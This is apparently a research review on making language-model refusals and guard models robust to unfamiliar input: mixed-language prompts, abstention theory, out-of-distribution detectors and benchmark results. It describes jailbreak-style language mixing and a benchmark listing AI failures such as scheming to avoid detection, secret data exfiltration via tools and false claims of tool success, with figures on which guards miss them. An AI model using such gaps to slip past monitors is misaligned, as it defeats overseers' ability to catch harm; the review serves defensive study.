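Developers rarely have enough natural mixed-language text, so they usually generate it. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) started with English and Korean sentences and had a language model insert noun phrases from one language into sentences in the other. One result is an English question about exercise with the words for "warm-up set" in Korean. Native speakers then said which language they would expect the reply to use, and the researchers kept the prompts on which at least two agreed.

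No dataset can cover every mixture of languages. The 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues tested give 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three. If each word of a ten-word sentence can be in either of two languages, there are 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 ways to mix them, or 258,566 versions of the sentence over all 253 pairs. Different scripts, spellings and word orders would add more. Most of these versions would sound odd to a bilingual speaker, but someone trying to get past a refusal need not write naturally. Training on mixed text is therefore useful only if models generalise from the mixtures they have learned to others.

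Oh and colleagues found some generalisation to mixed-language questions outside the training data, but they studied the language of the reply rather than safety. Models often answered a mostly English question in Korean because it contained a few Korean words. The researchers trained a 32B Olmo model on 1,079 preference pairs, each with one reply in the expected language and one in the wrong language. The share of replies in the correct language rose from 57.4% to 66.3% for English questions with Korean phrases, and from 32.5% to 49.1% for English questions with Chinese phrases, which were not in the training data. But when the instruction and the text it referred to were in different languages, results improved in one arrangement (77.8% to 84.0%) and worsened in the other (47.9% to 43.8%).

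Mixed text may also bring a model's activations for different languages closer together. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), Rooryck, Cai and colleagues pretrained small models on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese, with and without mixing. Mixing made activations for matching sentences more alike, especially between languages with different scripts, and the effect lasted through later training on separate languages. *Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (2026) reports that instruction training with three or more languages in one example still improves multilingual understanding. Closer activations might also raise the low harm scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages, but neither study tested this.

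Lemofouet and colleagues describe two studies that come closer to a direct test. Lim and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Singlish, a Singaporean form of English that draws on Chinese languages and Malay, and reduced its toxic output by 99%. MrGuard, a guard model trained on synthetic multilingual data, stayed robust against attacks that mix languages. But Singlish is one established mixture with its own conventions, and a guard model's success doesn't show that a chat model would learn to refuse.

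A more informative experiment would give two copies of a model the same amount of safety training, one on text in separate languages and the other on mixed-language text. It would then test both on harmful and harmless requests in language pairs that neither had trained on. This would show whether mixed text adds anything to ordinary multilingual training, which may already help with mixtures.

### Who writes the data, and who checks it?

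Translated data reflect the concerns of the people who wrote the originals. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a model recommending in Hausa that toxic local products were safe, a danger that writers of English test questions would be unlikely to think of. They also cite evidence that some harms change meaning in translation, and that adding naively translated data made a guard model for Singapore perform worse.

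Translated data can still work well if people or software filter it carefully. In a Hindi project that the review describes, 40,000 filtered translations matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. Another project, CultureGuard, adapted its data to local cultures, filtered it, and had native speakers check it. Its guard model outperformed models trained on translated English data on non-English tests, but it is unclear how much each step contributed.

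The template corpus allows a more controlled comparison because it can fill the same blank with either a generic term or a local group, event or institution. The two versions got past refusals about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that either version elicited were elicited by both. Local examples are therefore worth adding to cover weaknesses that generic ones miss, even if they are no harder to refuse on average.

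However, a language model chose those local references and another model checked them. Speakers of 11 of the languages rated the requests about 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and about 4.5 for cultural fit, but each language had only one or two raters. The corpus also gives each local version the harm label of its English original, although a reference to a real extremist group could make a request more serious.

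Speakers of a language can supply examples that neither translation nor a model would produce. In March 2026, the mobile industry association GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi invited people across Africa to test language models in local languages. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, participants made more than 42,000 attempts, and 4,216 tests from 307 contributors passed checking. Swahili accounts for 33.4% of these tests and Akan for 3.2%, or about 135. The published material includes no model results, so it does not yet show whether these tests find failures that translated ones miss. Developers who train on the tests would need new ones to measure the result fairly.

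### What more data cannot settle

Adding a language can weaken refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on new or invented languages made models less safe, even though the training text was harmless. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues measured a similar decline after ordinary instruction training, so the new language may not be the only cause. A team that adapts a model to Hausa or Amharic should then retest the model's refusals in both English and the new language.

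*Mood Matters* (2026) reports that even within a single language, refusal depends partly on the grammar of a request, because safety data contain too few kinds of sentence. The researchers found a feature in the model's activations that responds to a request's grammar. Strengthening it made the model refuse harmful requests that were not phrased as commands, and suppressing it stopped some refusals of commands. Adding more varied sentences to the safety data greatly reduced the problem. Speech adds further variation, and Ceccatelli and colleagues found that made-up words designed to resemble a particular language weakened safety further in spoken requests.

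Developers can add each of these forms to the training data and the tests only once they know about it. They can leave some known forms out of training to estimate how well refusal generalises, as several of these studies did with languages. But success in Basque or Georgian is weak evidence that refusal will work on an artificial code or a new way of distorting speech, because models learn much of what human languages have in common during pretraining.

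## What would principled abstention mean, and what can be guaranteed?

More training data helps with the languages and formats that developers think of, and with similar ones. Abstention is meant for the rest. To build a system that abstains, developers have to decide when it should abstain, how heavily to penalize abstaining, and how often it may be wrong.

### Coverage, risk and the cost of abstaining

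An abstaining system is a function g that takes an input x and returns either an answer or a reject symbol, written ⊥. For harmful requests, the answer is a decision to comply or to refuse, and ⊥ means that the system does neither. Two numbers describe how well it works:

- coverage = P(g(x) ≠ ⊥), the share of inputs on which it decides
- selective risk = the average loss over the inputs on which it decides

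Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, abstains on 100 and decides 9 of the other 900 wrongly. If each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 1%. A system can avoid all errors by abstaining on everything, so a low risk means little unless the coverage is also known.

How often a model should abstain depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces research on systems that can abstain back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Chow's rule, the standard one for trading errors against abstentions, is to take the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose, for example, that complying with a harmful request has a loss of 100, refusing a harmless one has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of 0.3 either way. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, the expected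 loss is 100p for complying, 1 − p for refusing and 0.3 for abstaining.

| Probability of harm | Cost of complying | Cost of refusing | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.3 | comply |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.3 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.3 | refuse |

Complying has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 100p < 0.3, so the system should comply when p is below 0.003. Refusing has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 1 − p < 0.3, so the system should refuse when p is above 0.7. It should abstain when p is between 0.003 and 0.7.

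Without the option to abstain, the system would refuse whenever p exceeded 1/101, or about 0.01, so it would have refused in most of the range where it now abstains. That range shrinks as the penalty for abstaining rises. With a penalty of 0.8, it runs from p = 0.008 to p = 0.2, and with a penalty above about 0.99, the system should never abstain.

### Why unfamiliar input needs separate grounds

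Chow's rule gives the lowest possible average loss if p is correct. Suppose a classifier assigns a p of 0.001 to requests in an encoding it has hardly seen, but 5% of them are harmful. Under the rule, the system then complies, with an average loss of 5 per request, nearly 17 times the loss from abstaining.

Developers can check the probabilities for familiar requests against labelled examples. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the requests in a group are harmful, they need about 1,000 randomly chosen requests from that group, none of them harmful. They have no labelled examples of requests in an encoding that nobody has used before.

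A classifier also does not reliably become uncertain when an input is new to it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels to assign. A model trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has some feature that distinguished the two animals in training. It may also be unsure about an ordinary picture that contains both a cat and a dog.

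The researchers found the same problem in text. They took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and set its uncertainty threshold to accept 95% of familiar examples. At that threshold, the model also accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples may often have been right. The other, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, so accepting those was more clearly a mistake.

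Some other common detectors measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. They have a related weakness, because a model may not learn features that its training didn't require. Li and colleagues trained an image model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their Mahalanobis distance (the distance from the centre of a data cloud, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction). The dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the AUC was 0.537, close to chance.

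Another approach estimates how much a model's predictions would change if it had learned from different data, for example by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. This kind of uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a small image experiment, adding familiar data to the training set made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

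A generative model can estimate how common an input is in the reference data, but that doesn't determine whether the input is more likely to come from somewhere else. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, but the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one is e^(2x − 2), which is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. A detector based only on rarity would score the two values equally, although 2 is much stronger evidence of an unfamiliar input. Developers can't calculate the ratio without knowing the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs.

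The right response to an unfamiliar input also depends on what has changed about it. Translating a request into Swahili usually doesn't change the correct decision, while a new kind of harm may call for a decision that the training never taught. When the correct decision stays the same, Li and colleagues say that a model should often generalise instead of merely flagging the input. Training an image model to be uncertain about a large set of outliers lowered its accuracy on altered but recognisable images by over 10%. By the same reasoning, good safety training in Swahili is better than a detector that flags all Swahili.

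### What a specification has to state

"Abstain on out-of-distribution inputs" is too vague to build or test. A specification needs five parts:

1. A named reference distribution. This could be the requests in a particular safety training set, with its mix of languages and topics. "The training data" is too vague, since it could mean pretraining or safety training.
2. A measure of distance, including where to apply it. For example, developers could use the Mahalanobis distance between activations at the last token of the request in a chosen layer.
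3. A threshold with a stated error rate, such as one that rejects at most 1% of new requests from the reference distribution.
4. An action on rejection. The system might ask for clarification or pass the request to a person, and these actions have different costs.
5. A test on inputs that played no part in the other four choices. If developers picked a layer because it detected Base64 well, Base64 can no longer show how the system handles an unfamiliar encoding.

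The distance measure is particularly hard to choose in advance. Li and colleagues compared image collections and found that the directions that best revealed one kind of unfamiliar image often made other kinds harder to detect. Similarly, a measure tuned to detect artificial encodings could miss mixed-language text.

The third part also covers only one of two error rates. Developers can use the reference data alone to estimate how often the system wrongly rejects familiar requests. The share of unfamiliar requests it wrongly accepts depends on which ones arrive, so developers can report that share only for particular test sets.

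### Restricting a model to permitted tasks

A customer-service assistant has a narrower job than a general chatbot, so its developers can list what it should answer and reject everything else. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call this scoping. If Q is the set of all requests, D the permitted ones and R the set of possible replies, they define a function

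f: Q → R ∪ {⊥}, with f(q) in R when q is in D, and f(q) = ⊥ otherwise.

The function must also keep the quality of replies to permitted requests high. Scoping requires the model to reject nearly all requests, whereas ordinary safety training requires it to reject only a small minority.

This work fills some of the five slots well. The reference distribution consists of named tasks from a public collection, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. Training used up to 2,048 permitted requests and 2,048 to reject. The action is a fixed sentence, "I cannot answer that." The tests include whole task categories that were left out of training.

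The distance and threshold are less explicit, because most of the methods train the model to answer or reject directly, without computing a distance. The nearest thing to a detector is a probe, a small classifier that accepts or rejects each request based on the model's average activations from every layer. The researchers measured how often each method wrongly rejected permitted requests, but they did not fix that rate in advance.

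In one experiment, researchers permitted Mistral-7B to do six kinds of classification and writing tasks and trained it to reject mathematics and programming. The table shows the share of requests rejected.

| Method | Permitted tasks | Rejected tasks seen in training | Task types not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
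| Direct preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The last column shows why the fifth part of the specification is needed. Every trained method rejected at least 95% of the task types it had learned to reject, but the rates for new types ranged from 28% to 91%. The probe did best on new types, but it also rejected almost a fifth of the permitted requests. When the researchers swapped the permitted and rejected tasks, the probe rejected only 4% of permitted requests and 93% of new types.

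Fine-tuning improved considerably when the rejected examples were more varied. Circuit breakers did relatively well with little variety, but their results depended heavily on settings such as the number of training steps. The researchers' automatic check for rejections had to detect both the fixed sentence and the disrupted output that circuit breakers produce.

Scoping, which limits a system to a list of permitted tasks, differs from harm detection. A harmful request can fall within a permitted task, such as a request to summarise dangerous instructions when summarising is permitted. A permitted request may also be in a language missing from the reference set, and the list of tasks doesn't specify whether the system should answer it.

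### A threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Conformal calibration is a statistical method that can supply the threshold. Developers take n reference inputs that they didn't use for training, compute a distance for each and sort the distances. To reject at most a share α of new reference inputs, they set the threshold at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 inputs and an α of 1%, k is 990.

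The guarantee holds because a new reference input's distance is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the last ten places, which happens 1% of the time. This argument works for any distance measure, even one that is useless for detecting inputs far from the training data.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration inputs and the new one would be just as likely in any other order. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, but it fails for a request in a new encoding, which comes from a different source, and for one that somebody has rewritten until it passes the threshold. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar inputs but doesn't limit how many unfamiliar ones the system misses, and with a poor distance measure it could miss them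 all.

The 1% is also an average over the whole reference distribution. If 1% of the reference requests are in Swahili, a system could reject every one of them, accept everything else and still satisfy the guarantee. Calibrating each language separately would prevent this, but it would require enough reference requests in each language.

Conformal calibration can instead limit wrong answers if developers have labels for the calibration inputs, but the same condition applies. Versions for data whose distribution has changed weight each calibration input by how much more or less common it has become, which developers can't calculate for an attack they have never seen.

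### What familiar data alone cannot teach

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on whether an algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. It defines detection as learnable if, as the familiar data grow, some algorithm's error approaches the lowest that any rule in a chosen class can achieve. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a stated set.

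They first show that if the set includes all possible distributions, detection is not learnable for any class with more than one way to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The difficulty arises when the same input could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution.

Suppose requests take three forms, A, B and C, and the reference data contain 90% A and 10% B. Half of all incoming requests come from an unfamiliar source. If that source produces only B, the best rule rejects B and gets 5% of decisions wrong, while accepting B would get 50% wrong. If the source produces only C, the best rule accepts B and makes no mistakes. The reference data are identical in both cases, so collecting more cannot show which rule to use.

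Fang and colleagues prove that even without such overlap, detection can be unlearnable if the rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible. The proof also assumes that some rule accepts infinitely many inputs and that each input is rejected by at least one rule.

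When familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, however, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets this condition, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ requests of just ten tokens. When all familiar inputs form a single class, the theorem also requires rules flexible enough to divide inputs in almost any way. An input missing from the data could then belong on either side, so in the worst case a learner would need to see a large share of all possible inputs.

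A more useful result applies when there are finitely many reference distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule is nearly as good as possible on both the familiar inputs and every unfamiliar source under consideration. This condition is plausible when the unfamiliar inputs look obviously different, such as images of different subjects in a different style. It fails for a harmful request disguised as an ordinary one if catching that request means rejecting ordinary requests too. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

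### Learning what to reject from the test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues obtained a guarantee for arbitrary test inputs by giving the learner more information. The learner receives n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q, which may be completely different from P, and it may reject inputs. The main assumptions are that one true rule f labels inputs from both distributions and that f belongs to a known class C with VC dimension d.

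A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the unknown rule accepts the numbers in some interval, and the training data show that 3, 4 and 5 are inside it and that 0 and 9 are outside. Then 4.5 must be inside, and 20 must be outside, because an interval containing both 5 and 20 would also contain 9. The number 6 could be either, so the system should abstain on it. A system that used only distance from the training data would abstain on 20 before 6, because 6 is much closer to the training numbers.

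Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any such class:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in C that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat the search on the rest until it finds no such classifier.

If h were still wrong on more than ε of the test inputs, f itself would qualify in the second step, since it fits all the training examples. The search can therefore stop only once the remaining errors are at or below ε. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it seldom rejects new inputs from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system wrongly answers at most 2ε of future inputs from Q and rejects at most ε of those from P, where

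ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With d = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 5%, ε is about 3.4%, so the bound on errors is about 6.8%. That is loose even for a very simple class. Some of this is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the total of errors and rejections can't fall faster than √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many examples.

The unlabelled test inputs are necessary because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. To demonstrate this, the researchers took one misclassified image of each of eight handwritten letters and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a neural network that decides what to reject without seeing the test inputs, handled unfamiliar upper-case letters well but failed on the copies. A simple version of the researchers' method, which learns to distinguish training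 images from test images, handled both because the copies formed a cluster that it could tell apart from the training images.

The theorem limits rejections only on familiar inputs, those drawn from P. On test inputs, drawn from Q, the rejection rate can be as high as the rate on P plus the statistical distance between P and Q. That distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If half of the test inputs come from P and half from a distribution that doesn't overlap with it, the system may reject slightly more than half. If none come from P, it may reject all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method as a substitute for collecting representative data, since a system could abstain far more often for some groups of people than for others.

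*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reduced the computation required. Its algorithm first separates inputs by the label h gives them. Within each group, it trains classifiers to flag test inputs that clearly differ from the training data, while flagging almost none of the training data. This needs a learner that can avoid one kind of error, and such a learner is generally easier to build than the one Rejectron needs.

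They also found that an efficient way to learn conjunctions with this guarantee would solve a problem that has been open in learning theory for decades. A conjunction is a rule that applies only when several conditions all hold, such as "harmful if features A, B and C are all present". Even with enough data to learn such a simple rule safely, the computation may therefore be infeasible.

### Why open-ended text breaks the assumptions

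The guarantee holds only if a fixed rule assigns one correct label to each input. Goldwasser and colleagues use illegal images as an example because under US law, as they describe it, legality depends on the image itself. Whether a request is harmful, however, can depend on who is asking, what they said earlier and which policy the company has adopted since training. Open-ended requests also have no single correct reply, so developers would first have to define what counts as an error.

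People also disagree about the labels. Suppose that even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both the training and the test distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee error and rejection rates that are both below √(η/8). When η is 10%, this bound is about 11%. The human checks of the template corpus showed that disagreement on this scale is realistic for safety data.

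The size of modern networks is another obstacle. A network with billions of weights can plausibly have a VC dimension of a billion or more. If d is one billion, the formula gives an ε above 1, which guarantees nothing, unless n exceeds 200 billion labelled examples. Real networks often generalise far better than such bounds suggest, but this has been observed only on the inputs people have tested and isn't guaranteed for arbitrary ones. Rejectron also has to find the classifier in its class with the fewest errors, which ordinary training of a large network isn't guaranteed to do.

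A guard model that only labels requests as harmful or harmless fits the theory better than a chat model does, because it has just two possible answers. It would still need a batch of unlabelled requests from the source it will face. The theory allows for several sources at once if developers have samples from each, but an attacker who switches to a new disguise creates a source they haven't sampled. Rejectron also examines test inputs together, whereas chat users expect immediate replies. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a check afterwards, for example once a day, and sending the rejected items to people for inspection. An operator could find a cluster of strange requests this way, but only after the model had answered them.

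## Can unfamiliar inputs be recognised from a model's internal representations?

The guarantee that Goldwasser and colleagues proved requires a sample of the unfamiliar inputs, which developers seldom have. Most practical detectors work without this sample and therefore lack the guarantee. They use a model's predictions or activations to score how unusual each input is compared with a set of familiar texts.

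### Three measures of unfamiliarity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ).

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Lowering one token's probability to 0.001 raises the perplexity to 9.5 in a text of four tokens, but only to 2.13 in a text of 100. Perplexity can therefore miss a long conversation with only a few strange words.

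A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a new activation lies from the kth closest activation in a set of reference texts. Using the tenth closest rather than the closest, for example, makes the score less sensitive to a single odd reference text. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it requires storing and searching the whole set of reference activations.

The Mahalanobis detector summarises the reference activations by their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. The distance of a new activation x is

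D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

Suppose the reference activations have a mean of (0, 0), a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and no correlation. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean is √(36/9) = 2 for the point (6, 0) and √(16/1) = 4 for the point (0, 4). The second point is more unusual, even though its ordinary distance from the mean is smaller, because the reference activations vary less vertically.

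When activations have thousands of dimensions, even familiar inputs lie far from the centre. If the activations follow a bell curve in d dimensions, the squared distance averages d, so an activation of 2,560 numbers typically has a distance of about 51. A distance is therefore hard to interpret until developers compare it with the distances of familiar inputs.

### Seven failures left out of training

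Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test whether such detectors help a guard model. They trained their own guards on restricted data because, to test existing guards fairly, researchers would have to discover several new kinds of failure, and developers would probably train the next generation of guards on those failures.

The guards learned from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, none of them meant to show the following failures:

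- jailbreaks, in which the assistant answers a disguised harmful request
- false claims about tools, such as saying that a failed action succeeded
- hidden tool use, such as secretly sending a user's data to someone else
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an effort to avoid detection
- extreme sycophancy, in which it flatters the user instead of answering truthfully
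- controlling replies, which subtly steer the user into harming themselves

For scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies, the prompts resemble those in the training data and only the replies are new. A language model checked samples of the guards' training data for each failure. It found matches in 7.8% of the sample for controlling replies and at most 2.9% for the others. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checker.

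Each threshold was set so that the system flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22. Recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system flagged, was then measured.

The perplexity detector was a model fine-tuned to predict the safe training conversations. The Mahalanobis detector used the guard's own activations at the last token of the conversation. To combine a detector with the guard, the researchers calculated

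guard score + λ × detector score,

and chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. No unfamiliar examples influenced the choice. The table shows recall for guards based on Gemma-2-9B. The last column is for a guard without detectors that also trained on the other six kinds of failure.

| Failure | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors | Guard trained on the other six |
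|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The paper reports that the two detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include a test set of familiar unsafe conversations, on which the guard's recall was about 91% with or without the detectors. On the seven new failures alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

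The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and scheming, and barely helped with insecure code or either kind of tool deception. A false claim about a tool may take up only a few words of a long conversation, so its effect on perplexity is diluted, as described above. The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better without perplexity, catching 8.5% of hidden tool use and 1.8% of insecure code.

Feng and colleagues also compared small guards with detectors to large guards without them. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both detectors scored 36.7% on the paper's average, about the same as a 32-billion-parameter guard without detectors (36.0%). The Gemma models don't show the same advantage. A 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors scored 34.8%, below the 9-billion-parameter guard alone, and adding both detectors to a 27-billion-parameter guard raised its score only from 40.4% to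 40.8%.

The gain also depends on how many false alarms an operator can accept. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the two detectors raised the 9-billion-parameter guard's average recall by only 1.8 percentage points, from 33.7% to 35.5%, compared with 6.1 points at a rate of 2%.

### Can varied training data replace a detector?

Training on the other six failures gave an average recall of 51.8% on the one left out, compared with 39.2% from adding the detectors. Some of this gain comes from similarity between the failures. For example, training on hidden tool use helps a guard recognise false claims about tools.

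To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers trained separate guards, each on one extra kind of failure. For each failure, they counted the conversations flagged by at least one of the six guards not trained on it, and compared this with the number flagged by a single guard trained on the other six failures together. If variety helps a model learn a more general concept of misbehaviour, the single guard should flag more.

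It caught more scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool use (40.7% against 23.5%), but fewer jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%). The other four results differed by less than 3 percentage points. With the largest Qwen model, the single guard caught 7.3% of false claims about tools, compared with 27.8% for the six separate guards. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

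The comparison probably understates the value of variety, because each of the six guards may flag a different 1% of the familiar safe conversations. Together they could raise false alarms on up to 6%, while the single guard is limited to 1%. Still, no amount of variety in this experiment made insecure code easy to detect, and a developer can't know in advance which new failures will resemble the old ones.

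### What happened to harmless Swahili

The researchers then ran the same systems on the 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, keeping the thresholds they had set on familiar conversations. The table shows the share of these conversations that each system flagged, next to its average recall over the seven new failures.

| System | Recall on new failures | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
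| Guard alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 39.2% | 97.8% |
| Guard with a model's stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |

The Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly everything in Swahili, even though its threshold allowed only 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. A change of language shifts the activations in directions where the reference data barely vary, and the formula magnifies differences in those directions. The last row uses a separate model's confidence score that each conversation was acceptable. This score caused few false alarms in Swahili, but adding it to the smallest Qwen guard slightly lowered recall.

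Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut its false alarms in Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, without lowering average recall. This repair takes little effort for a language that developers know about and can check. However, the added examples shorten distances for all Swahili inputs, including harmful ones. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to test whether the repaired detector would still catch them. The guard's 0% false-alarm rate in Swahili is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a guard that never flagged anything in Swahili would have the same rate.

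### Modelling only safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, propose dispensing with harmful examples altogether. Their system, T3, learns what safe text looks like and flags whatever departs from it. It doesn't read the protected model's activations, but uses three separate encoders, which are models that turn a text into a vector. For each encoder, it computes four numbers that describe how a prompt sits among its neighbours:

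- precision, which is 1 if the prompt falls inside the neighbourhood of at least one safe reference text, and 0 otherwise
- density, which reflects how many such neighbourhoods it falls inside
- coverage, which is 1 if the prompt's own neighbourhood contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise
- recall, the share of all reference texts inside the prompt's own neighbourhood (a different use of the word from the recall of a guard)

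The neighbourhood of a reference text extends to its kth closest reference text, and that of a prompt extends to its kth closest prompt among the others in the test. T3 then fits a statistical model to the resulting 12 numbers for safe text and flags any prompt whose numbers are improbable under that model.

The reference data were about 40,000 texts, mostly ordinary instructions and questions. The paper says they included nothing harmful, but its appendix lists a source that the researchers elsewhere describe as containing "extensive toxic content". Checking replies with T3 every 20 tokens added only 1.5 to 6% to the generation time of a very small model.

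On OffensEval, a collection of offensive messages, the better version of T3 flagged 2.0% of safe texts at the threshold that caught 95% of the offensive ones. The paper contrasts this with 75.2% for "the best baseline", but three other systems in its table flagged fewer safe texts than that baseline. Llama Guard 3 flagged 70.0% when the researchers used its probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts, PolyGuard (another guard model) flagged 53.2%, and Perspective (a commercial service) flagged 51.7%. On another collection, Civil Comments, Perspective flagged fewer safe texts than T3 (14.1% against 17.2%).

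T3's results also depend heavily on the encoders it uses. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter encoder, its false-alarm rate on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1%.

### A score that depends on the other prompts

A prompt's coverage and recall depend on the other test prompts. Suppose the safe reference texts lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, the prompt lies at 10, and k is 2. If the other test prompts lie at 10.1 and 10.2, the prompt's neighbourhood has a radius of 0.2 and contains no reference texts, so the prompt looks unfamiliar. If they lie at 3.5 and 4.5 instead, the radius is 6.5 and the neighbourhood contains the reference texts at 4 and 5. Coverage is then 1 and recall is 0.4, so the same prompt looks much more familiar.

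This matters because a test built from one benchmark contains many similar harmful prompts, while on a live service a new attack may arrive alone among ordinary requests. When the researchers used only precision and density, which don't depend on the other test prompts, false-alarm rates rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. T3's low false-alarm rates in these tests therefore come mostly from comparing test prompts with one another. This comparison may work well for reviewing large batches of logged requests, where clusters can form, a use Goldwasser and colleagues proposed for their own method. The results are weaker evidence about how well T3 judges requests one at a time.

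### Harm, language or source?

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 works equally well in 14 languages with no training outside English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts, one version had an AUC between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. The AUC of DuoGuard, a guard model, ranged from 0.825 in Russian to 0.993 in French.

The test design leaves the cause of these scores unclear. For each language, the harmful items came from RTP-LX or a second safety benchmark, while the safe items came from OpenAssistant, a separate collection of conversations. A detector that responded only to the language could get a nearly perfect score in German by ranking German text, harmful or not, above safe English text. The Mahalanobis detector in MOOD behaved this way with Swahili.

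The paper's appendices don't report how often T3 flags harmless text in any particular language other than English. The simplest test would be to run T3, with the threshold already fixed, on harmless German prompts from the same source as the harmful ones.

Language can't be the whole explanation, because T3's AUC on English RTP-LX prompts was also 0.980. A difference in style or source could produce a high score there and on several of the English tests. HatEval, for example, consists of Twitter messages, and a detector can separate tweets from instructions without measuring whether either is harmful. OpenAssistant includes conversations in many languages, and the appendix has no description of removing the non-English ones. If they stayed in, the reference data were not purely English, and the test would have been harder for a detector that responded only to language.

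T3's results in specialised fields have the same weakness. Its AUC was above 0.99 for harmful requests about code, but the safe items were general prompts rather than harmless requests about code. The researchers note that nearly every detector they tried could distinguish mathematics from philosophy or cooking.

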